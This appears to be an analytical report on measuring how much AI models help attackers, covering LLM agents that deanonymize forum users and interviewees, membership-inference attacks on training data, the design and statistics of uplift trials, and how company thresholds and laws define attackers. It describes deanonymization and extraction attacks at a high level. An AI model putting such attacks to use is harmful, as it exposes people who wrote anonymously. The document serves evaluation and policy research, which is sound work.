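Thees and colleagues contrast their result with a 2007 study that named only about 5% of 172 drivers from location data. AI can't account for all of the improvement. The older attack used poor address-matching software and a phone directory that had no listing for 43% of the drivers' reported addresses. The Swiss agent could search many more public sources, and people listed in a residential register were easier to identify. Because both the data and the model were better, we can't tell from this comparison how much each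 contributed.

There are hints that models sometimes exceed skilled people. GPT-5 beat a specialist algorithm in the Netflix experiment when it had only two ratings, and few human readers could have named Piper from her schoolwork. An investigator with Piper's published articles might have recognised her style, but would first have had to think of her as a candidate. A model has been trained on the work of a vast number of authors and can consider many of them at once.

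Reducing the work per target can also amount to a new ability when there are many targets. Checking the 100 shortlisted accounts for each of the 987 LinkedIn users by hand, at two minutes per account, would take about 3,300 hours, so almost nobody would attempt it. A model mainly saves time for a detective pursuing one person, but it lets a company or government try to identify everyone on a forum, which was impractical before.

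Models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications using widely available AI tools and a few plain-language prompts. Lermen and colleagues later found probable matches for nine of 33 interviews from the same collection. Nobody could check either set of matches against the scientists' real names. Li's result shows that the method is easy, but Li is a privacy researcher, so it doesn't show how often a novice would succeed.

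None of these studies gave investigators and models the same anonymous records, web access and time. The evidence that models cut the cost of an attack is therefore much better than the evidence on whether they are more capable than a skilled person.

### People who had already identified themselves

Researchers need to know the right answer to score an attack, so they tend to test it on people who have made their identities public. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The subjects in AgentDoxx had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Someone with a reason to hide would probably have revealed less, which would reduce recall.

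Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that a confident guess should still usually be right in other settings, because the attack has no reason to make more false matches among ordinary users. That doesn't follow even if the rate of false matches stays the same, because precision also depends on the number of correct matches. In the Hacker News test, the attacker made about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. If careful users were a tenth as easy to find, the attacker would make about 45 correct matches and still four or five wrong ones, so precision would fall from 99% to about 91%. If they were a hundredth as easy to find, about half the matches would be wrong.

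Test sets like these probably also exaggerate how much models can do from memory. Of the 822 people in AgentDoxx, 350 were journalists, filmmakers, and company founders or chief executives, who are more likely than most people to appear in a model's training data.

Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs. The 48% in the synthetic test may therefore be well above the risk to an ordinary participant. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the bias, though, because Wen and Li used a weaker model for the real interviews and couldn't confirm the answers.

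Splitting one account in two, as in the film test, avoids choosing people who had revealed their names. But it creates another bias, because two halves of the same account tend to resemble each other. Someone with a secret second account may write about other subjects there or deliberately change their style. The Swiss location study had a better mix of people, because the researchers didn't select volunteers for their online presence. Its agent named 42% of the 43 volunteers, although the sample was small and included only people who had agreed to take part.

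### Attacks that never look at the model

Membership inference, like the attack on the Texas hospital records, targets the model itself. It tries to determine whether a particular text was in the model's training data, which could reveal, for example, that a developer had used someone's private messages. Evaluating it requires the same kind of baseline, an attacker who never uses the model.

Many published attacks failed to beat that baseline. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate such attacks. Their simple "blind" attacks, which used only the texts, beat the best published result on all eight, though on some by less than a percentage point.

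The gap between blind attacks, which don't use the model, and attacks that do was largest on WikiMIA, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The texts from the training data dated from before 2017 and the others from after 2023, so an attacker could often tell them apart by their dates and vocabulary. A blind attack that counted words identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best attack that used a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. The models may still have leaked information about their training data, but the test couldn't measure it because the two groups of texts were so easy to tell apart by date.

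*FiMMIA* (2025) describes checks on several newer test sets for text and images, most of which still had large differences between the training and non-training examples.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using models saved partway through training. It compares texts each model had already seen with texts it was due to see later. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the two groups should have differed only in whether the model had seen them. As expected, blind attacks did no better than guessing. But none of the six published attacks did significantly better than guessing either, on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

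*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found some leakage even after matching training texts with outside texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. It measured the chance that an attack would score a random training text above a random outside text, which is 0.50 for guessing. Blind attacks, which don't use the model, scored 0.50, while the best attacks that used the model averaged 0.68. Curated maths problems were the easiest to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts moved scores by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat guessing.

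Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have succeeded with stronger attacks by training many comparison models, which was too expensive for Wang's team to repeat. An attacker would also need a great deal of computing power, so the people who could exploit this leakage are mostly those who already have substantial resources.

A blind attack can sometimes guess where a text came from, but it can't reproduce a private phone number that the attacker has never seen. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (*On the Privacy of LLMs*, 2026) tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from models trained on a public collection of company emails. They extracted more from larger models, and more when the information appeared more often in the training data.

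## How should evaluations control for what the attacker already has?

An evaluation can show how side information changes a model's uplift only if the evaluators deliberately vary what each participant starts with. Most human trials so far have tested one kind of person with one set of materials. A better design is simple, but it needs far more participants than most evaluators have recruited.

### A trial with four groups

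Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a map of a company's network changes how much a model helps someone break in. Volunteers would attack a practice network with only the map, only the model, both, or neither.

The evaluator first records what participants know, which files and accounts they get, what software they can use, how long they have and how much computing they can pay for. These starting conditions limit what the result can show. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study, quotes a researcher who warns that a trial has to restrict people to a few routes to the goal. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

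The next step is to measure participants' skill before assigning them to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring knowledge of the field and skill with AI, the two factors likely to affect a person's gains most. It suggests using a practice task as well as a questionnaire. Measuring early matters because people who have already worked with a model may judge their own abilities differently. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues collected baseline surveys in the fifth of 39 sessions, after the laboratory work had begun.

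The evaluator then sorts people by skill and randomly assigns novices and experts to groups separately, so that chance can't put most of the experts in one group. The guidelines advise this for any trial with fewer than 500 people. In a very small trial, matching individuals works better. The penetration-testing trial used matched pairs, but a trial with four conditions would need sets of four similar people.

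Evaluators can choose at random who gets the map, which they can't do with ten years of experience. Experts also tend to differ from novices in age, confidence and patience, and any of these could explain a difference in uplift between the two groups. When the map is assigned at random, a difference in uplift between people with and without it must be due to the map or chance.

Everything else should be the same for all four groups, including the time limit and the screen layout, and the graders shouldn't know who had the model. The evaluator should report all four success rates. In the hospital example, the model added 4 percentage points without a password and 10 with one, so an average uplift of 7 would be wrong for both groups. A complete result might read: "Among novices with a network map, the model raised the share who got in within eight hours by 12 percentage points, compared with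 a search engine."

### When the comparison group gets help too

Volunteers who aren't given the model can still get help from AI built into search engines. They can also consult a chatbot after hours, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out. Drug trials rarely have this problem, as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, because patients who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere.

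When some of the comparison group secretly use the model, the trial usually understates uplift. If the model adds 20 points but 30% of the comparison group use it to the same effect, the trial will measure 14. This contamination can also create a false interaction between expertise and uplift. If 30% of the experts in the comparison group cheat and none of the novices do, a model that adds 20 points for everyone will seem to help novices more.

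Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that participants could use only during study hours, and blocked AI on the laptops and the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding these four from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

The right response is less obvious when many people break the rules. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest removing the rule-breakers, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit to cheating and the evaluator can exclude their data. But those who cheat may be the most determined participants. If so, removing them would leave a weaker comparison group than random assignment produced. The *Principles and Guidelines* approach is safer. It keeps everyone in their original group for the main result, and estimates the effect on people who followed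 the rules only as a check.

Evaluators can cause contamination by giving both groups something the model would have provided. This probably happened in the virology task where every novice received the key paper. Instructions can have the same effect, since a novice can learn what to look for from a list of steps or a question in expert vocabulary. Withholding the paper from everyone would misrepresent attackers who have it, so it is better to give it to a random half of each group, as with the network map.

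Skill with AI causes a different problem because it affects only the group that has a model, so it changes the uplift directly. All the Active Site participants had a four-hour AI lesson, and the results apply to people with roughly that much practice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often fail to distinguish how well people use AI today from how well they would use the same model after a few more years of experience. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it with that experience. An evaluator could estimate this by pairing some volunteers with a skilled AI user, as Anthropic did in its crop exercises, and leaving others to work alone.

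### Why 150 people aren't enough

Suppose N people are in four equal groups and their individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The average uplift, which statisticians call the main effect, compares the half with the model to the half without it. Its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is the difference between two uplifts, so it includes the chance error of four averages, each from only a quarter of the people:

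4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the main effect, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes another four times as many people, or 16 times as many in total.

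The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. His original post (2018) checked it by simulating 1,000 people with a standard deviation of 10, and found standard errors of 0.63 for the main effect and 1.26 for the interaction. The required sample grows quickly as the interaction shrinks. According to a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

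In a trial of 150 people where about half succeed, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for the average uplift and 16 for the interaction. Evaluators usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), which requires an effect at least 2.8 times its standard error. The trial can therefore reliably detect an average uplift of 23 points or more, but an interaction would have to be at least 46 points.

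| Uplift for novices | Uplift for experts | Average uplift | Size of interaction | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0 | 23 | 46 | 150 |
| 35 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 600 |
| 29 | 17 | 23 | 12 | 2,400 |

The Active Site trial and Aguirre and colleagues' trial of cyberattacks each had a little over 150 participants. Others have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares past studies, including laboratory trials with eight and ten people.

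A trial with 150 people has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction in the last row. If it does detect one, the estimate will average about 39 points, more than three times the true value, because only a large overestimate would be statistically significant. Finding "no significant difference" between novices and experts in a trial of this size is therefore weak evidence that they gain equally, and any significant difference is probably too large.

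Gelman's factor of 16 is a starting assumption that doesn't always hold. If a model helps only one group, as in the first row, the interaction is as easy to detect as the average uplift. Some side information may work this way, such as a password required for access. Evaluators with a small budget should therefore test the information they expect to matter most.

Evaluators should also recruit equal numbers at each skill level. If only 20 of the 150 people were experts, the standard error of the interaction would rise from 16 points to 24. Testing skill, the map and the model together takes eight groups. Finding out whether the map changes the model's uplift more for experts than for novices takes a very large sample, because the variance of that estimate is 16 times that of the main effect.

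Evaluators can recover some precision by having each person do one task with the model and a similar one without it, as in the reverse-engineering trial. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs a quarter as many people to compare the uplift of novices and experts, or 150 instead of 600. It works badly when people learn from the first task, because someone who has watched a model break into a network will remember the method when working without it.

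### Cheaper tests without volunteers

Researchers can test an AI agent with many levels of information because they can run it hundreds of times without recruiting anyone. The tests of software flaws used a hint ladder, which gives an agent more information about the same target at each step.

A hint ladder measures a model's success at each level of hints, so it shows how much the hints help the model. To calculate uplift, which is how much the model helps an attacker, evaluators would also have to measure how well people or older software do with the same hints. Running two models on the same ladder is easier and shows whether the better one depends less on hints.

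Repeated runs are also a poor replacement for more targets. A hundred runs against one flaw give a precise success rate for that flaw but little evidence about other flaws. Counting partial progress helps when few attacks succeed. For example, AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, so evaluators could compare agents that never finished.

In privacy tests, the attacker is often a program, and researchers can measure the baseline by running it without the model, as they did with the Texas hospital records and the "blind" attacks on training data. These tests take little effort, and researchers can easily vary how much data the attacker holds. But a weak baseline program makes the model look better by comparison, as the poorly configured algorithm did in the Netflix experiment. When the model replaces a human investigator, the baseline must also include people.

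Evaluators can also use a language model to simulate the volunteers. A researcher from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that simulated users could pilot a trial cheaply and reveal tasks that are badly designed or have unintended shortcuts. Paskov and colleagues caution that simulated users should supplement human volunteers, not replace them.

The main weakness of using a model to simulate a novice is that the simulated novice can still draw on the model's knowledge. Its prompts may include questions a real novice would never think to ask. The simulation also can't test whether a person's hands are steady enough for laboratory work. Adding 10,000 more simulated users would reduce the random error but not this bias.

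### Where the guidance conflicts

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether its users contributed anything or just passed on its answer. They also recommend varying how familiar people are with the model, what tools it has and how much computing power it uses, because these factors could turn a modest uplift into a dangerous one.

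Their main measure is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. This ratio makes tasks easier to compare, but it doesn't show the baseline. A fivefold uplift could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 5% to 25%. By their proposed standards for detecting such an effect, a study would need more than 900 people for the first and about 150 for the second.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio of aided to unaided success is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has created a new ability, but a small trial could produce the same result by chance. If none of 38 unaided people succeed, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as 8%. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would avoid most of these problems.

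The guidance also conflicts on which mistakes matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a dangerous effect, so they want 95% power and lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes. The *Principles and Guidelines* framework puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, which could set a bad precedent in a new field. For new findings, it calls for a result that chance would produce less than once in 200 trials, instead of the usual once in 20.

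Meeting either standard takes about 1.7 times as many people as a conventional trial, and meeting both takes about 2.5 times as many. The 600-person trial in the table would need about 1,500 people to meet both. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, half had 110 participants or fewer and only three had more than 1,000. If evaluators can't meet both standards, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority makes more sense for catastrophic misuse, because a developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard later but can't recall a model whose weights are public.

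*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects the search for statistical power. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and that evaluators should combine measurements with detailed descriptions of how AI helped. Descriptions can explain a result; for example, a recording might show that a novice with a network map never thought to give it to the model. But developers do have to decide whether to release a model, and a few cases can't show how often the same thing happens.

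### Are trials too slow?

Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The RAND cyber trial ended in January 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April could already do what the trial's participants almost never managed. A model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was designing its study, and the team could no longer use the earlier version.

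This is a serious objection to using one trial as a verdict on models in general, but benchmarks can't replace trials. A benchmark gives a model the same score whoever uses it, so it can't show who benefits. It also can't show whether attackers will use the ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that models could write convincing phishing emails by late 2022, yet phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre didn't rise notably in 2023. That fits their view that writing the email isn't the main obstacle, although slow adoption could also explain the lack of a notable rise.

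Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The forecast would be a weighted sum, U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + …, where U is the uplift, each B is a benchmark score, and the weights β come from past trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a set limit.

There isn't much data to fit such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations, and only five have enough information to calculate a ratio. The formula also has no term for the user. To forecast who benefits, it would need measures of side information, multiplied by the benchmark scores so that a better model could help some people more than others. Only trials that vary both side information and model capability can supply the data for this.

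When a new model comes out, evaluators can reuse an earlier trial's tasks and its comparison group's scores, and test only the new model. The comparison group worked without AI, so its scores don't depend on the model. RAND did something similar when it gave its old challenges to a new agent. This saves a lot of testing, but later volunteers may differ from the original ones, and search engines keep improving. Evaluators would still need to recruit a small new comparison group from time to time.

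### Giving the attacker everything

In a worst-case test, the evaluator supplies whatever a strong attacker might have, such as documents, source code, passwords, specialist software and an expert operator. The evaluator also switches off the model's safeguards and may train it further on the harmful task. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) places this kind of testing at the start of an investigation, when evaluators want to know whether a model could do the task even once.

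An evaluation is most informative when the model fails. Goldstein and Sastry argue that a model that can't do something even after training for it is unlikely to do it without that training. Similarly, a model that can't succeed with every document and password probably can't help an attacker who has fewer. One fairly cheap test can therefore cover many kinds of attacker, which no trial of volunteers can do.

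The reassurance depends on the evaluator having found the model's best performance. Goldstein and Sastry cite research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results, so an evaluator can never rule out a better prompt. They recommend a safety margin that counts a near miss as a success, because the model might succeed with later training or tools. AISI also found that results improved with larger computing budgets and showed no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at one budget may succeed at ten times that budget.

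More information doesn't always help. Some hacking agents scored higher without their libraries of notes, and one did better without a description of the flaw. A worst-case test should therefore try several combinations of materials, as well as all of them together.

Success is harder to interpret than failure, because an attacker with the source code, a password and an expert operator might have succeeded without the model. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the test with the same supplies but no model. Even then, the result applies only to the best-equipped attacker, who may gain the least from the model. For example, an evaluator who ran the Netflix experiment only with eight known ratings would have missed the large uplift that GPT-5 gave an attacker who knew two.

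If an attack succeeds, the evaluator can remove the items the model was given one at a time until the attack fails. If it fails without the password but not without the network map, an attacker using that model needs the password more than the map. The evaluator can then focus the budget for a human trial on the people who matter most, those who have a password or could get one but couldn't carry out the rest of the attack alone.

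## What does this imply for capability thresholds?

A trial can trigger safeguards only if the company's threshold covers the kind of attacker the trial tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe the attackers in their biology thresholds. Their cyberattack thresholds mostly describe the model or the damage instead, and none of the three companies has a threshold for privacy.

### Whom do the thresholds describe?

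The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | Attacker | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | None stated |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent doctorates | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
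| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | None stated |
| OpenAI: cyber, High and Critical | None stated | None stated |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
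| Google: cyber | None stated | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI's wording may change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

#### Biology

Anthropic cites an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example of a basic technical background. Someone with such a degree may know more biology than the volunteers in the Active Site trial. If people with some university biology gain more from a model than complete beginners do, as Chan and colleagues expect, a trial of beginners will understate the uplift that the threshold is meant to cover.

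Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that already has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Without AI, the team would also have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" and the weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19. The threshold therefore takes most of the attacker's side information as given and depends on whether the model can supply one missing part. Anthropic's crop exercises are the closest published test of this, but they were small and the task was defensive.

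Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, according to a news report carried by Webull.

#### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do without people. At the High level, a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal".

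An attacker using such a model would need almost no side information. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI added that Astra could do this "with the right tools and access", so someone still had to supply the tools and access.

These definitions are weak because a model might help skilled people enormously before it can work alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes this point about the High threshold. Developers could cover the gap by stating which attackers they have considered. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers specify the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and consider attackers from novices to state-level groups.

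Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The company covers cyberattacks in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California law. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. He understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

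#### Privacy

The companies reserve these thresholds for disasters, and unmasking one anonymous writer doesn't qualify. Anthropic does investigate surveillance, which is one of seven areas of misuse in its September 2026 report. But a government that identified every critic on a forum could severely harm many people at once.

A privacy threshold would need to specify the attacker's data as well as the model's ability. In the Reddit film test, the same attack identified a far larger share of the people who had discussed many films. A developer could, for example, measure how many of 1,000 anonymous accounts a model identifies from 50 posts each, at 99% precision.

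### What happens when other models are already public?

Suppose a person has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, a 4% chance with models that anyone can already use, and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is 4 percentage points over no AI, but only 1 point over the models already available. If ten successive releases each add 1 point measured this way, none of them crosses a 2-point threshold, although together they add 10 points.

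Existing public models are available without a newer model, so they count as side information for anyone using the newer one. Comparing a release with existing public models therefore shows how much harm the release adds, while comparing it with a fixed baseline shows how dangerous AI has become overall.

The companies use both comparisons, at different stages. Any baseline they state for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is fixed. They may then consider competitors' models when deciding which safeguards the model needs. Google's framework treats the added risk as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

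Anthropic also allows such arguments, under certain conditions. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the comparison. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. Its August 2026 report covers both kinds of risk, which Mowshowitz approves of.

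Companies have good reason to consider competitors, because if an equally capable model is free to download, strict filters inconvenience legitimate users and delay an attacker by perhaps an afternoon. But if three companies each cite the other two as a reason not to add safeguards, none of them adds any, even though all three could reduce the risk by acting together. Google acknowledges that some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic cited the same problem as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for everyone.

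The most capable public model that will help the attacker sets the baseline. A better model that reliably refuses does not raise it. Companies can remove a closed model from the baseline by withdrawing it or improving its safeguards, but a model that people have already downloaded stays there permanently.

Fixed baselines become harder to reproduce every year. An evaluator can't easily recreate the tools of 2021 now that search engines include AI. A baseline with only 2023's models is easier to recreate, because a developer that has kept an old model can give it to the comparison group.

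### How a novice threshold can miss the more dangerous model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices and 20 experts each attempt the same kind of attack once. Model A helps the novices more than Model B does, but Model B helps the experts much more.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift for each novice | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Extra successes among 1,000 novices | 1.0 | 0.1 |
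| Uplift for each expert | 1 point | 10 points |
| Extra successes among 20 experts | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Total extra successes | 1.2 | 2.1 |

If a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' success by at least 0.05 points, it will restrict Model A. It will release Model B without those safeguards, even though Model B adds nearly twice as many successful attacks.

This conclusion depends on how many experts there are. Model B adds more successful attacks than Model A only if there is more than one expert for every 100 novices. With five experts instead of 20, Model A would add 1.05 successful attacks and Model B 0.6. Nobody has a reliable count of either group, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If Amodei is right that people with the necessary training rarely want to cause mass destruction, there are very few experts to count.

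The severity of attacks can matter as much as their number. An expert might choose a more important target or make a more dangerous weapon. If each expert's attack did ten times as much harm as a novice's, even with only five experts Model B would cause as much harm as 5.1 novice attacks, compared with 1.5 for Model A.

Companies already rely on assumptions like these when deciding how carefully to protect a model from theft. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time didn't need to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger covered by the weapons threshold then in force came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so a few employees capable of stealing it wouldn't change the risk much. Google recommends less than its strictest security for models that cross its weapons threshold, partly because the people likely to gain most from them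 probably couldn't steal them. Both arguments fit Model A. In Model B, a handful of highly trained people account for nearly all the added harm, and some of them might work for a government that could steal the AI model.

The example also shows why a developer can't measure the totals directly. Even if no novice succeeded without the model, a trial would need roughly 16,000 novices for an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 0.1 percentage points. Evaluators have to measure easier tasks or partial progress and judge what those results imply about a complete attack.

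### Four possible responses

#### Separate thresholds for different attackers

In the example, the company could add a second threshold that Model B would cross, such as an uplift of 5 points for experts. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds work this way, as do OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology. Separate thresholds also let a company match its safeguards to the attacker. Filters that reliably stop a student may not stop a well-funded team, which can pay people to find ways around them or try to steal the model. Anthropic therefore recommends stronger protection against both circumvention and theft for novel weapons.

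In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, called a "tracked capability level", for help with weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. Only the severity of the harm differs, since the threshold still concerns people or groups with low to medium resources.

Separate thresholds can miss a model that falls just below each of them. Suppose the novice threshold is 0.1 points and the expert threshold is 5 points. A model that adds 0.09 points for novices and 4 for experts crosses neither, but it adds 1.7 successful attacks. Model A adds 1.2 and does cross the novice threshold. Separate thresholds also require a trial for each type of attacker, and experts are hard to recruit.

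#### Assuming the best-informed attacker

A developer could instead base its threshold on a worst-case test, in which the attacker starts with everything except the model. The developer then doesn't have to guess how many novices and experts there are. This approach especially suits open models, which developers can't withdraw if an unexpected group turns out to benefit.

When a model succeeds in such a test, the developer has to decide whether the threshold should measure capability or uplift. Most strong models may cross a capability threshold because the test gives them so much information, and the threshold will then no longer distinguish a dangerous release from an ordinary one. An uplift threshold may miss models that mainly help novices. With 5,000 novices and 20 experts, Model A would add 5.2 successes and Model B 2.5, but only Model B would cross a threshold of 5 points of uplift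 for experts.

#### Calculating expected harm

Google's thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds like a quantity that someone could calculate. A simple version would add up the following for every kind of attacker:

added harm = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × a₀ × p₀ × H₀)

N is the number of attackers, a is how often each one attacks, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. Values marked 1 are with the model, and those marked 0 are without it. If a model doubles both N and a while p and H stay the same, expected harm becomes four times as large, but a trial that measures only p would find no uplift.

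In December 2025, Barrett, Murray and colleagues published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided each attack into steps using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, then estimated how an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change the risk models' inputs. A computer combined the estimates thousands of times, each time drawing new values from their uncertainty ranges. The results indicated that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, and that the relative size of these effects varies with the kind of attack.

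To do calculations like these, people have to state assumptions that a written threshold can leave out, and the results show which assumptions matter. If the number of experts in the example could be anywhere from five to 50, Model A adds between 1.05 and 1.5 successes and Model B between 0.6 and 5.1. A company comparing the two models would learn more from a better count of experts than from another trial of novices.

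A precise-looking answer may rest on guesses. Small errors multiply, so if an attack has ten steps and each estimate is 10% too high, the estimated overall chance of success is 2.6 times too high. The link between benchmark scores and real attacks also depends mostly on expert judgement, and simulated experts may all make the same mistake. Researchers can check some cybersecurity estimates against records of frequent attacks, but catastrophic biological attacks are too rare for that.

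#### Controlling the side information

Governments and companies can also try to keep attackers from getting what they need besides a model. In the invented hospital example, taking the model away from an attacker who has a password reduces the chance of a break-in from 70% to 60%, while changing the password reduces it to 5%. This kind of control also works against people who use open models.

Controls are most effective on things a model can't produce or work around. Screening DNA orders, for example, would still be useful even if every model gave perfect instructions. Restricting a document is less effective if a model can reconstruct its contents, and filtering the document out of training data does little to stop a user who already has a copy. For privacy, where there is no threshold to trigger safeguards, limiting how much personal data organisations publish or keep may be the most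 practical protection.

Patching removes flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic works with a limited group of organisations responsible for critical digital infrastructure. These organisations use Claude Mythos to find and fix flaws. But if system owners are slow to install the patches, finding more flaws could give attackers more one-days to exploit.

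Verified access uses side information differently, as evidence of who should be allowed to use a model. Professional security testers and criminals often make the same technical requests, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore planned to block penetration testing and similar work on Claude Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Verification should stop most malicious novices, because they have no employer or client to vouch for them. It is much less effective against a trained insider, who has genuine credentials and may also benefit most from Model B.

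### Do laws define risk by capability, uplift or outcome?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines all three. It defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is closer to a capability test.

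The law's treatment of public information resembles an uplift test. It excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, so the baseline doesn't change each time someone releases a new model. But the exclusion treats a public document as equally available to novices and experts.

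For cyberattacks, the definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. If 20 experts used Model B and directed every step, their attacks might fall outside the definition, just as they might fall below OpenAI's High threshold. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explains that the law also lets companies set their own thresholds, which they must publish.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on capability. Companies that sign it have to define levels of risk by what their models can do, although they may add estimates of the risk itself. The code also considers uplift, because it describes weapons and cyber risks partly as making attacks easier for people who couldn't otherwise carry them out.

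The European approach could cover privacy. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a company could follow the code, includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights among the risks to consider. However, its four main categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a company would have to identify mass unmasking as an additional risk before the framework required any action on it.

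In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a US federal law that would cover models capable of posing catastrophic risks, with further thresholds based on developers' revenue and spending. The proposal includes cyberattacks, which Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. Revenue and spending are easy to check, but no one can tell from them which attackers a model would help.

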